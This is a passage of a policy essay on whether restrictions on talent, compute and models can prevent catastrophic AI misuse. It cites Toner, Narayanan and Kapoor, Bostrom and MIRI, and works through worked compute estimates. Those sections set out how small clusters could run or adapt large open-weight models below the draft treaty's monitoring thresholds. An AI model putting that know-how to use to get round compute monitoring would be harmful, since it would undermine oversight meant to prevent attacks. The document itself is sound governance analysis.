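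DeepSeek is also a good test of whether restricting education abroad would work. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution examined the careers of about 200 of the company's researchers. More than half had studied and worked only in China, and about a quarter had ever had an American affiliation. The quarter with American experience may have contributed more than their numbers suggest. But American visa rules could not have directly affected most of the team, who had learned their skills in China.

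Vetting is more promising because it targets access. The United States requires an FBI background check for anyone who handles the most dangerous pathogens. Insiders are a real danger. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, although a later National Research Council review found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't prove it. If the FBI was right, the attacker already had the skill and the materials, and AI would have added little. AI companies face a similar insider risk with their model weights. Barnett and Scher ask how developers can properly vet their staff when so many have international ties.

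A vetting rule can stop a small project that needs someone inside a laboratory or an AI company. But a trained biologist who fails the check still has the same skills. The rule withholds the pathogen or the model, so it belongs with the controls on materials and weights.

MIRI's proposals go much further. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. MIRI wants to restrict research as well as chips because experiments can be small. Scher cites an analysis by his colleague Peter Barnett of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of those innovations needed less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. That is under half of what the treaty would let anyone keep unmonitored, so a lot of useful research could take place within the limit. Scher knows of no method that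 could reliably find every cluster of this size.

He therefore lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing forbidden research. Inspectors could interview researchers, put auditors inside AI companies and monitor employees' computers. Researchers might have to submit their plans before starting work and their results before publishing. The police could pretend to recruit for a secret project and see who accepts. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* gives tracking key researchers its highest rating for technological readiness and monitoring their research its middle one. But many countries would need new laws to do either, and courts might strike down some of those laws.

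MIRI has a fair reply to the claim that skill is too hard to identify. If only tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, and most of them work for a few well-known companies, a government could find most of them. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would reduce the total effort to 1–10% of its current level, or the equivalent of 300 to 3,000 people if 30,000 do this work now. He calls the estimate speculative, and it depends heavily on whether people expect to get caught. The reduction would also matter much less once AI systems could do the research themselves.

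Like a cap on training compute, these restrictions don't stop someone from misusing a model that is already available. To restrict the skills this requires, governments would have to interview and monitor biologists, chemists and security professionals on a similar scale. There are far more of these people than AI researchers, they work in far more places, and society depends on what they do. Scher does not propose this, and he warns that even with AI researchers, governments could use some of his methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

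### Refusing, reporting and changing jobs

Skilled people can also withhold their labour. Sastry and colleagues note that this makes talent a means of governing AI even if it is a poor target for regulation. They give the example of Project Maven, a US military contract that Google gave up after its employees protested. They also cite a 2019 survey in which a considerable number of AI researchers said they would probably join workplace protests if asked to work on projects they objected to. Protests put pressure on a company that needs its staff and cares about its reputation, but a terrorist group would hide its plans from people who might object.

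Refusal can still hinder a small group that has to recruit an expert, because every person it asks may report it. Let $a$ be the chance that an expert agrees, and $r$ the chance that an expert who refuses reports the approach. If the group asks one person after another, its chance of finding a willing expert before anyone reports it is:

$$\frac{a}{a + (1 - a) \times r}$$

Suppose a group approaches experts one at a time, and, to use invented numbers, one in 50 would agree to help and one in ten of the others would report the request. The group then has about a 17% chance of recruiting someone before it is reported. If three in ten would report it, the chance falls to about 6%. A careful group would do better by approaching only people it already trusted. Aum Shinrikyo had scientists among its members, so it didn't have to ask strangers. A group might also avoid the risk if AI could replace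 the expert.

Making reporting easier and safer could therefore help a lot, and it requires much less surveillance than most of Scher's other methods. He considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most effective ways of finding covert projects, and suggests anonymous channels, asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. That agency pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects in penalties, and has paid out more than \$2 billion since 2010. A case against a terrorist cell would not bring in a large fine, so a government would have to fund the reward itself. California's frontier AI law protects some employees of AI developers who report catastrophic risks, but not everyone else who might notice an attack.

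The people who know most about a plot may be the least able to report it. About a dozen members of Aum's inner circle carried out its crimes themselves, so they had a strong reason to stay silent. Other members helped run the weapons facilities, often without knowing what the facilities were for. The cult murdered a member who wanted to leave. An anonymous channel would have helped with some of these problems, and an offer of protection or leniency would have helped with others, but people who believe in an attack will not report it for any reward.

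Neighbours did report the smell when the cult released its supposed anthrax from a building in a residential area. Police took samples but didn't test them until after the subway attack. More reports would not have helped unless someone had investigated them.

Governments can also try to steer people into safer work before anybody recruits them. Barnett and Scher call human experts "a critical node" and cite the payments to former Soviet scientists as a precedent. They also ask whether countries that agreed to halt AI development should change their immigration laws to attract and keep relevant experts. Micah Musser, who led CSET's survey, says governments are reluctant to try talent policies because they can be politically charged or slow to produce results.

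Steering experts is easiest when a government knows who they are and can offer something they want. Many former Soviet scientists needed an income, and research grants gave them one. Aum attracted people who felt their lives lacked purpose, so a grant might not have kept them out of the cult.

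## The case that restrictions only buy time

Skill is hard to restrict because people can pass it on. Some researchers think the inputs specific to AI will eventually become hard to restrict too, as chips get faster, training methods improve, and somebody publishes or steals a model good enough for an attack. They conclude that restrictions can at best delay attackers, and that governments should use the delay to build defences that will still work once the restrictions have failed.

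### Why restrictions weaken

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, makes this argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She distinguishes between frontier targets and fixed-capability targets. A government with a frontier target wants to influence whichever models are currently best. This stays feasible because the best models keep getting more expensive to train, so few organisations can make them. A government with a fixed-capability target wants to keep one ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, away from dangerous people. This gets harder because the ability gets cheaper every year after somebody first achieves it. Toner thinks a task that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later.

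An attacker needs a model that is good enough, not the best one, so the level of capability that restrictions must keep from attackers stays fixed. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

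Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) describe the same difficulty for regulators in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. If a rule applies above a fixed level of ability, it covers more and smaller developers each year, and might one day cover private citizens. Applying it only to the most advanced models keeps it practical, but it then stops covering older models that are still dangerous. To avoid this problem, MIRI's draft treaty would restrict research into better algorithms as well as training, the kind of growing intrusion Toner expects.

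### Who wants a delay and who rejects restriction

Toner is open to tracking chips, guarding weights and adding safeguards to models, and she values the current delay before open models match closed ones. But she objects to making indefinite restriction the goal. In her experience, many people who call for nonproliferation turn out to want something close to her position, such as holding back open releases by a year or two so that defenders can prepare.

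Bernardi and colleagues also want both restriction and adaptation, by which they mean reducing the harm from an AI capability without changing who has it. They recommend releasing frontier models in stages to give society more time. Lennart Heim, one of the co-authors, also co-wrote the main paper in favour of governing compute. In a 2023 interview with Rob Wiblin, *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, he said that controls on compute would buy some years. After that, he and Wiblin expected governments to depend on having better AI than criminals do, which they found more frightening than reassuring.

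The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are much more hostile to restriction. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they reject nonproliferation, their term for chip export controls, licences to build models, and bans on open weights. With limited exceptions, they think such measures make society less safe in the long run. They soften their position a little in a 2026 essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, where they accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare and call chip export controls a modest intervention. But they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier, so restriction can't gain much more time than that.

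### The adaptation interval

The adaptation interval, which Toner calls an "adaptation buffer", is the time between a capability's first appearance at a leading laboratory and its wide availability. During this interval, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Toner suggests gaining more preparation time by delaying the capability's spread and forecasting it earlier.

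Let $D$ be the time needed to put a defence in place, $L$ the length of the interval, and $F$ how long before the interval begins defenders start work. If $D$ is greater than the other two combined, society is exposed for:

$$\text{time exposed} = D - (F + L)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a defence takes 30 months, defenders start six months before the capability appears, and the interval lasts 12 months. Society is then exposed for a year. A restriction that lengthens the interval by six months halves the exposure, and so does a forecast that leads defenders to start six months earlier. But if defenders respond to the restriction by starting six months later, the exposure still lasts a year and begins six months later.

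The interval can also be much shorter than it looks. A developer may use a model internally for months before outsiders learn what it can do. Toner also warns that someone could find a technique that makes already downloaded models much better at hacking. There would then be no interval for that ability, and restricting new models wouldn't help.

Toner thought in 2025 that the interval had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. She cited OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of providing meaningful help. The US policy on screening synthetic DNA, one of the defences she wanted, won't take full effect until October 2027. If she was right, this fairly simple defence will take full effect more than two years after the interval began.

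### What defenders can do, and how long it takes

Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoiding, defending against and remedying harmful uses. For a terrorist cyberattack on a power grid, avoidance includes international agreements that help police catch the attackers. Defence includes using AI to find and fix flaws in the grid's software before anyone exploits them. Remedies include backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid. A society that does all three doesn't depend on identifying the attacker's model.

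Writing a software fix can be quick, but getting everyone to install it takes much longer. Microsoft released a fix for a Windows flaw in March 2017, and about two months later the WannaCry attack used that flaw to spread around the world. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack affected at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England. In 2022 the US Cyber Safety Review Board estimated that a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software, would remain in some systems for perhaps a decade or longer. AI can help find flaws faster, but it does little for a hospital that can't take its machines offline to update them.

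Strengthening physical infrastructure takes longer still. In 2024 the US National Infrastructure Advisory Council reported that large power transformers took between 80 and 210 weeks to arrive, so a utility could wait up to four years for spares. Developing new defensive tools also takes time. Bernardi and colleagues praise two US government research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, for investing in tools to protect infrastructure before AI that finds flaws became widespread. The resulting contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, ran from August 2023 to August 2025, and operators still had to adopt the tools afterwards.

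The fastest precedent for developing a new vaccine is Covid-19. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and the first vaccine to complete large trials received authorisation in the UK that December. Researchers had already spent years studying related viruses. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, wants to reduce the time to 100 days. Detection can start sooner than vaccination, but detection systems also take time to build. The United States launched its national system to test sewage for the virus in September 2020, and years later it still covered only part of the population.

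If Kapoor and Narayanan are right that restrictions buy only months, well-run companies could repair their software in that time, but nobody could re-equip a power grid. Governments therefore have to start the slow defences before they know exactly which capability is coming. This is easier when the defences have other uses. Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment and developing broad-spectrum antivirals, which would also help in a natural pandemic. But because some defences take so long, each extra month of delay is more valuable, which also supports restrictions that could last for years, if any can.

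Staged releases, by comparison, have been short: apart from its advanced cyber functions, GPT-6 Astra reached paying customers within days.

### What restriction costs

Narayanan and Kapoor think limiting powerful AI to a few companies creates single points of failure. If thousands of applications depend on the same model, an attacker who finds a weakness in it can exploit all of them. They compare this to the 2000s, when so many computers ran Windows that a single worm could spread through a large share of them. Concentration also leaves safety research to the few companies whose staff can examine the models closely. And a government that relied on nonproliferation would be badly prepared if somebody leaked a model's weights.

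Restriction also gives the state more power. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a government would need to license releases and limit open weights to keep capable models from spreading, and that its demands would grow as the technology got cheaper. They note that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The episode is a good warning about how a government can misjudge a technology, but it doesn't show that the same would happen with AI, because encryption never gave a small group the means to kill thousands of people.

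Kapoor and Narayanan propose three signs that an intervention is "extraordinary" and needs an unusually strong justification. The signs are that it restricts people because of expected harm, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal democratic processes. The first two also apply to DNA screening, which burdens innocent suppliers to prevent future attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan support screening anyway, so their objection to restricting models must rest mostly on how burdensome the restrictions would be and how poorly they would work.

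The third drawback is that defenders lose useful tools. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model can't reliably distinguish attackers from defenders, because most steps in an attack look harmless on their own. A request for a persuasive email, for example, can look the same whether the email is for marketing or fraud. They would put the defences where the attack arrives, in email filters, browsers and operating systems. In their view, if developers make models useless for finding software flaws, defenders lose a tool while determined attackers train their own models.

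The email example is convincing, but developers can judge some other requests much more easily. Few people, for instance, have an innocent reason to ask for detailed help making a pathogen more dangerous. Developers also now give vetted defenders more capable versions of their models, which makes restrictions less of a hindrance for large security companies, though not for a small hospital.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) makes a related case for AI that learns how a system normally behaves and responds when something unusual happens. One critic of Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI is not normal technology*, thinks their policy conclusions may be correct for the opposite reason, because if AI is exceptional, it is even more important not to slow down defenders.

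### Problems with relying on resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand shocks and limit the damage. They sort the measures into four groups. The first three are protecting institutions such as the free press, building technical expertise in government, and developing specific defences and early warnings. They think all three help however AI develops. The fourth includes releasing open models and promoting competition, which could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they want policymakers to pursue it cautiously and be ready to change course.

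Publishing weights fits badly with that advice because it can't be undone. A cautious version of the policy would publish a model only after its abilities had been available through a closed service for a while, which amounts to the kind of delay Toner favours.

Resilience also needs many organisations to act. Congress has to provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals and utilities have to change how they work. A restriction may require only an order from the president to a few companies. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is not good at coordinating this kind of work and that its record on resilience has been underwhelming. They see this as a reason to fix the government, which may be right, but a policymaker who has to choose this year should compare restrictions with the resilience the government is likely to achieve.

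### The vulnerable world hypothesis

All these proposals assume that an adequate defence exists and that society can afford it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom questions that assumption in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

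Bostrom's main example is an imaginary history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In that history, governments couldn't remove those materials from the world or keep the method secret for long. He thinks humanity was lucky that a real bomb needs material that is very hard to make.

Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three parts. States can't reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, the world can't reliably solve problems that need global cooperation, and people have a wide range of motives, including a few people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation, Bostrom means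 something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than 50% in global economic output lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

A technology can threaten civilisation without being very easy to use. Bostrom imagines a weapon that takes five semi-skilled people a year to make. Most cities would probably survive if the weapon were a small nuclear bomb. But if it were a disease that could kill billions after one release, only one group would have to succeed, and he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

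Reducing the number of potential attackers wouldn't help much in such a world. Bostrom estimates that halving it might lower the risk by only 5–10%, because nobody knows whether devastation would take one attacker or thousands. Suppose one person in a million would attack, which is 8,000 people worldwide. Suppose also that the number of attackers needed is equally likely to fall in any tenfold range, from one upwards to some number above 8,000. The risk is then proportional to the logarithm of the number of attackers, and halving that number changes it by a factor of:

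$$\frac{\ln 4{,}000}{\ln 8{,}000} \approx 0.92$$

That is a fall of about 8%. On the same assumptions, a control that stopped nine in ten attackers would reduce the risk by only about a quarter, but the same control achieves a tenfold reduction when the expected harm depends on the number of successful attacks.

Bostrom agrees with Toner that buying time can be useful. He wants to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, ideally so that protection comes first. But this doesn't solve the problem if protection is much harder to develop than the weapon. The only general remedy he sees for weapons that individuals can make is policing that catches nearly everyone who starts to prepare an attack. He describes a world in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI alerts officials to suspicious behaviour. At his figure of \$140 per person, this would cost a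 little over \$1 trillion a year.

Bostrom acknowledges that such a system could help a despotic government stay in power, and he doesn't claim that the benefits would outweigh this. But he argues that waiting for clear evidence of danger could be a mistake, because the system would take years to build and a dangerous discovery might come with only days of warning. He considers building it in advance and leaving it mostly unused, but admits that this would make totalitarianism easier to impose.

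The economist Robin Hanson, replying in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. Narayanan and Kapoor's general objection to estimates of AI risk applies here too. They think nobody can give a well-founded probability for such events, because there are no similar past events to count. Bostrom's argument doesn't require a precise probability, only one high enough to justify the danger of mass surveillance, and he leaves open whether it is that high.

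The hypothesis is a serious objection to relying on defence alone, but it doesn't show that restricting AI would work. If dangerous models get cheap and no defence exists, the restrictions still weaken and the world is in more danger.

### Attack and defence in software and disease

For software, people who favour resilience have to assume that defenders will find and repair most serious flaws before attackers use them. Kapoor and Narayanan have some evidence for this. For years, free automated tools have been better than unaided people at finding flaws in programs. Attackers could use these tools too, but defenders had better access to their own systems and made the tools a routine part of security. A repair also protects every computer that installs it, so one discovery can help millions of users.

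The same history includes a bad transition, when, as Kapoor and Narayanan recall, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI. Someone who favours restriction need only assume that attackers would have the advantage for a while and that defenders would use a delay to catch up. These assumptions are fairly modest, and they support a temporary restriction better than a permanent one. Defenders would also need early access to the restricted models, since otherwise they would be waiting for the same tools as the attackers.

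The balance looks worse for disease. A vaccine can't be sent to everyone like a software update, and an infection keeps spreading while scientists develop one. Suppose 100 people have a new disease and the total number of infections doubles every five days. With nothing to slow it, the total would reach about 105 million in 100 days, the target time for a vaccine. If masks, better ventilation and early detection slowed the doubling time to ten days, the total would be about 100,000. Real epidemics don't grow this steadily for so long, but the comparison shows why defences that slow any disease matter so much. Resilience can be enough only if these defences are in place beforehand and work against a pathogen that somebody may have designed to defeat them.

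People who want long restrictions on biological capabilities have to assume that defence will take years, though not that it is impossible, that one failure could be catastrophic, and that the restricted model is what the attacker lacks. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the last assumption because information about biological weapons was already widely available online. If Anthropic's account of Fable 5's biological abilities is right, their argument is weaker than it was in 2025.

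Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want to counter biological weapons by limiting access to dangerous materials and screening purchases, which Bernardi and colleagues would class as avoidance. Bostrom suggests similar partial measures, including checks on biotechnology customers, and would prefer that a few closely monitored companies make DNA instead of letting anyone buy a machine to make it. They disagree about how vulnerable the world is, but all would restrict the materials for a biological weapon.

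## How much computing power misuse requires

Limits on compute can hinder an attacker only if the attack needs a lot of it. Training one of today's largest models takes tens of millions of times more operations than running a good open-weight model for a day or so.

### Four kinds of project

Training a frontier model from scratch takes the most computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the largest publicly known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. It also finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so some developer may well have passed $10^{27}$ FLOP by now. Outsiders can't easily check, because developers often keep the number secret (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model*, 2025). Barnett (*The Closing Window*, 2026) thinks a frontier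 model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

Specialised biological models vary widely in how much computing power they take to train. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives a figure of about $10^{20}$ FLOP for the first AlphaFold, around a thousandth of what OpenAI's GPT-3 took. At the chip speed and rental price used earlier, that would take a single H100 about four days and cost roughly \$500. AlphaFold 2 needed more, though still under $10^{23}$ FLOP, and the company EvolutionaryScale said in 2024 that the largest version of its protein model, ESM3, had taken over $10^{24}$. These are all general tools for studying proteins, so they give only a rough idea of what a dangerous model would need.

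The computing power needed for the other two projects, adapting an open-weight model and running one, depends on the model's size and how much text it processes.

### A worked example

Many large open-weight models use only some of their parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word). Suppose a model has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token. As a rule of thumb, running a model takes two operations per active parameter per token:

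$$2 \times 49 \text{ billion} \approx 10^{11} \text{ FLOP per token}$$

An attacker who used 100 million tokens would therefore need about $10^{19}$ FLOP. That many tokens is around 75 million English words, which would take someone about 5,000 hours to read.

Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust the parameters. If the developer trained this model on 20 trillion tokens, the total would be:

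$$6 \times 49 \text{ billion} \times 20 \text{ trillion} \approx 6 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

This is about 600,000 times as much as the attacker used. Training the finished model on another billion tokens to adapt it would take about $3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, or 1/20,000 of the computing power used in the original training.

| Project | Approximate compute | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Train a frontier model | $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP or more | Developers rarely publish the figure |
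| Train the example model | $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | Amount of training data; failed runs and experiments |
| Train a specialised biological model | $10^{20}$ to over $10^{24}$ FLOP | Which abilities the model needs |
| Adapt the example model on a billion tokens | $3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP | How much new data the project needs |
| Run the example model for 100 million tokens | $10^{19}$ FLOP | How many tokens the task takes |

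The rule of thumb leaves out the extra work of handling very long conversations, which could make the last figure several times larger. The number of tokens is a much bigger unknown. An attacker who needed 10 billion tokens instead of 100 million would use 100 times as much compute, though the developer would still have used 6,000 times as much as the attacker.

### Why memory sets the minimum

The number of operations determines how long a job takes, but the chips also have to hold the model. At one byte per parameter, the example model takes up 1,050 gigabytes (GB). An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so storing the weights alone takes 14 of them. The example model's size is realistic, as Barnett gives about 1,000 GB for the weights of the top open models.

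Scher and colleagues' draft treaty limits unmonitored hardware to 16 H100s and caps chip memory at 1,280 GB. The example model fits within that limit, leaving about 230 GB for the conversations it is processing. Storing each parameter in two bytes would require 27 chips, which exceeds the limit. Using half a byte would require only seven, usually with some loss of quality. The largest open models are therefore close enough to the limit that whether they fit depends on how many bytes are used to store each parameter.

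Scher and colleagues added the memory cap to prevent someone from splitting a forbidden training run among many small clusters, not to stop people from running models. The limit has to be high enough to avoid affecting ordinary people, and few individuals own more than 16 H100s. It would allow two standard servers with eight H100s each, but not three in the same building. To stop people from running the example model at half a byte per parameter, the limit would have to cover clusters of seven H100s, which many more laboratories and small companies own.

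Barnett thinks a dangerous model would very likely run on a cluster too small for the treaty to monitor. To contain such a model, governments would have to monitor even small clusters, either to detect forbidden kinds of work or to verify that the chips ran only approved models.

Speed would not be much of an obstacle either. If 14 H100s ran at 30% of their maximum speed, they would finish the 100 million tokens in about 40 minutes. Chips that are generating text often spend most of their time waiting for data from memory, so a more cautious assumption is 1% of maximum speed, at which the job would take about 20 hours. Renting the chips for 20 hours would cost under \$1,600 at the earlier price. Buying them would cost several hundred thousand dollars, which rules out most individuals but not a group as rich as Aum Shinrikyo.

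Training the example model on 16 H100s would take about 40 years at 30% of their maximum speed. MIRI assumes the chips run faster. It calculates that such a cluster would reach the treaty's ceiling of $10^{24}$ FLOP in 730 days, which matches chips doing 8-bit arithmetic at half their maximum speed. At that rate, training the example model would take 12 years, still far too long for anyone planning an attack. So the limit would stop a small group from training such a model but not from using it.

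Adapting the model would also fit within the draft treaty's limits, which forbid further training of existing models above $10^{23}$ FLOP and require monitoring above $10^{22}$. Someone could train the example model on about 34 billion additional tokens before reaching the monitoring threshold. A small group probably couldn't collect that much specialised text.

### The access effect and the performance effect

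All these figures are for current methods and chips, and both keep improving. Pilz and colleagues model what this does to the spread of AI capabilities. An actor invests an amount of money $i$, which buys a compute budget $b$, which produces a model with performance $p$:

$$b = f_h(i), \qquad p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))$$

Here $f_h$ describes how much computing a dollar buys, and $f_a$ describes how well the available algorithms turn computing into performance. Both rise over time, which has two effects. A given level of performance gets cheaper, so more actors can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys better performance, so the biggest spenders can reach new levels (the performance effect).

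Suppose a model gains a dangerous ability once its performance passes a certain level. At first nobody can afford to train such a model. Then a leading developer trains one, later a smaller company does, and eventually an individual can. By the time the smaller company gets there, the leader may have reached a second, more dangerous ability. Training costs can fall very quickly. Getting an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over \$1,000 in 2017 and \$5 in 2021. In 2022, the company Mosaic claimed it could match the language model GPT-3 for a tenth of its 2020 cost.

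The basic model assumes that everybody's spending stays constant and that everybody benefits equally from new methods. Pilz and colleagues relax both assumptions, and each change favours the leaders, who have increased their spending much faster than others and keep some of their best methods secret. Their spending had grown enough by December 2025 that the largest data centre could repeat a training run the size of GPT-4's more than 20 times a month (Lee 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*).

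The model also assumes that people can use only AI systems they have trained themselves, which leaves out published and stolen weights. Scarce compute can therefore protect people at most until falling costs make training affordable, and the protection may end much earlier.

The performance effect helps defenders if a better model can counter a worse one. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz write that this could work for software flaws, but they are much less hopeful about biology. A very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a mediocre one. Leaders also lose their advantage when performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs could already read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so more computing power can barely improve them. If helping a novice follow a known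 laboratory procedure has a similar ceiling, models trained with little computing power will eventually do it about as well as those trained with much more.

### How fast training gets cheaper

By many estimates, the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses that rate to calculate that a model requiring 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have required about 1,000 two years later. The table applies this rate, and one twice as high, to the example model.

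| Yearly fall | Now | After one year | After two years | After three years | Time on 16 H100s after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | $6 \times 10^{24}$ | $2 \times 10^{24}$ | $7 \times 10^{23}$ | $2 \times 10^{23}$ | About 18 months |
| 6 times | $6 \times 10^{24}$ | $1 \times 10^{24}$ | $2 \times 10^{23}$ | $3 \times 10^{22}$ | About ten weeks |

(The last column assumes 30% of maximum speed, at which the job takes 40 years today.)

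Over three years, the compute needed falls 27-fold at the lower rate and 216-fold at the higher one. Chips also get about 1.3 times cheaper each year for the same performance, which cuts the cost by a further factor of just over two. MIRI puts the cost of $10^{24}$ FLOP at around a million dollars, so the example model would cost about \$6 million now. Three years later, it would cost about \$100,000 at the lower rate or \$13,000 at the higher one. These figures cover only the computing. The group would still need the data and people who know how to train a model.

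The real rate could be well outside the range in the table. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects published estimates, whose error bars run from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. It gives a best guess of 10 times, with an 80% chance that the rate is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses only models from 2023 to 2025 and gets 16 or 60 times, depending on how it averages the results. It forecasts about 20 times over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a critical review from February 2026, lists several estimates of only 3 to 4 times.

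If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, it takes about 25 months to fall by a factor of ten, compared with less than seven months if it falls 60-fold a year. At the faster rate, a regulator who set a threshold with a tenfold safety margin could lose the whole margin before the rule came into force.

The estimates vary so much partly because good data is scarce. A common method is to find later models that match an earlier one with less training compute and draw a line through them, sometimes with only three points. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses this method to check its main results. Developers seldom disclose their training compute, and they can train a model to do well on popular tests without making it equally good at real work. The older estimates also mainly cover the first stage of training, while much of the recent improvement has come from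 later stages.

Small groups may also gain less from new methods than the headline rates suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as training runs get larger. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Epoch AI reports that in the paper's experiments, a modern transformer was 6 times as efficient as the older design at $10^{15}$ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at $3 \times 10^{16}$. But the paper extrapolates from tiny experiments to runs about 100,000 times larger, so it is weak evidence about the models that matter here.

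Better training data, including data written by a stronger model, probably explains much of the rest. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of the model it learned from and took 3% of the compute. Followers can therefore catch up with much less compute once someone has trained a strong model and let others use it. This helps a small company copy a leader, but a small group planning an attack would usually find it easier to download the company's model.

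### What the small-model study found

Puri's January 2026 study of small models also measured how quickly they are improving. He averaged each model's scores on six tests in areas such as mathematics, reasoning and following instructions, using results for more than 5,000 language models from a public leaderboard. The model size needed to reach an average of 35% had fallen about tenfold in a year.

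Puri based his simulated campaigns on real cases. He split each one into the text, images and audio that a model would have to produce, and measured the computing power needed to generate each piece on an Nvidia V100. He varied uncertain details, such as the length of a fake voicemail, to get a range for each campaign. Much of the range for every campaign was within the capacity of a single V100 or of Apple's M2 Ultra, a desktop computer chip, and the United States did not restrict exports of either chip.

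The test scores don't establish how useful such models would be to an attacker. The highest average score on the leaderboard was only 52%, so a model that scores 35% is far from excellent, and Puri warns that developers may have tuned their models to the tests. He cites better evidence for persuasion, including an experiment in which a model with 7 billion parameters was more politically persuasive than a human control group, but the study has no comparable evidence about weapons. A small model can write a plausible scam with little knowledge, but helping someone fix a failed laboratory procedure requires it to get obscure details right.

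Puri argues that harmful campaigns can matter even if limits on compute keep them small, citing one around the Brexit referendum with only 50,000 to 100,000 posts. He adds that someone designing a deadly pathogen might need very little compute. This claim matters more for catastrophic misuse, but he gives no simulation or measurement to support it. It is plausible for an attacker who mainly needs advice, since even the much larger model in the worked example could produce 75 million words within a day. Whether the advice would be good enough depends on the model rather than the number of chips.

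### When running a model takes a lot of compute

Compute could become a bottleneck again if models can do the hardest tasks only by reasoning for a very long time or making a great many attempts. Barnett points out that if a model becomes dangerous only with a great deal of inference, people may be able to use it that way only on large clusters, which would already be monitored under a treaty.

In the worked example, sixteen H100s could process 140 million tokens a day at 1% of their maximum speed, or 4 billion at 30%. Suppose each independent attempt at a task uses 10 million tokens and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. An attacker would need about 700 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. The cluster could finish them in about two days at the faster rate or seven weeks at the slower one, so its small size would hardly limit the attacker.

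If only one attempt in 100,000 succeeded, the attacker would need about 70,000 attempts. The same cluster would take between five and a half months and nearly 14 years, while a developer with 100,000 such chips could finish within a day. A limit on cluster size would therefore be a serious obstacle only for tasks at which the model almost always fails. A better model might succeed far more often and remove the obstacle without any more chips.

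Repeated attempts help only if the attacker can tell which one succeeded. A program can often test each attempt automatically in software, but biology usually requires an experiment, so more inference there mostly produces more untested plans. Heavy inference is therefore most likely to matter in cyberattacks, where governments have few other inputs to withhold. Heavy use would also make an attacker who rents computing power easier for the provider to notice.

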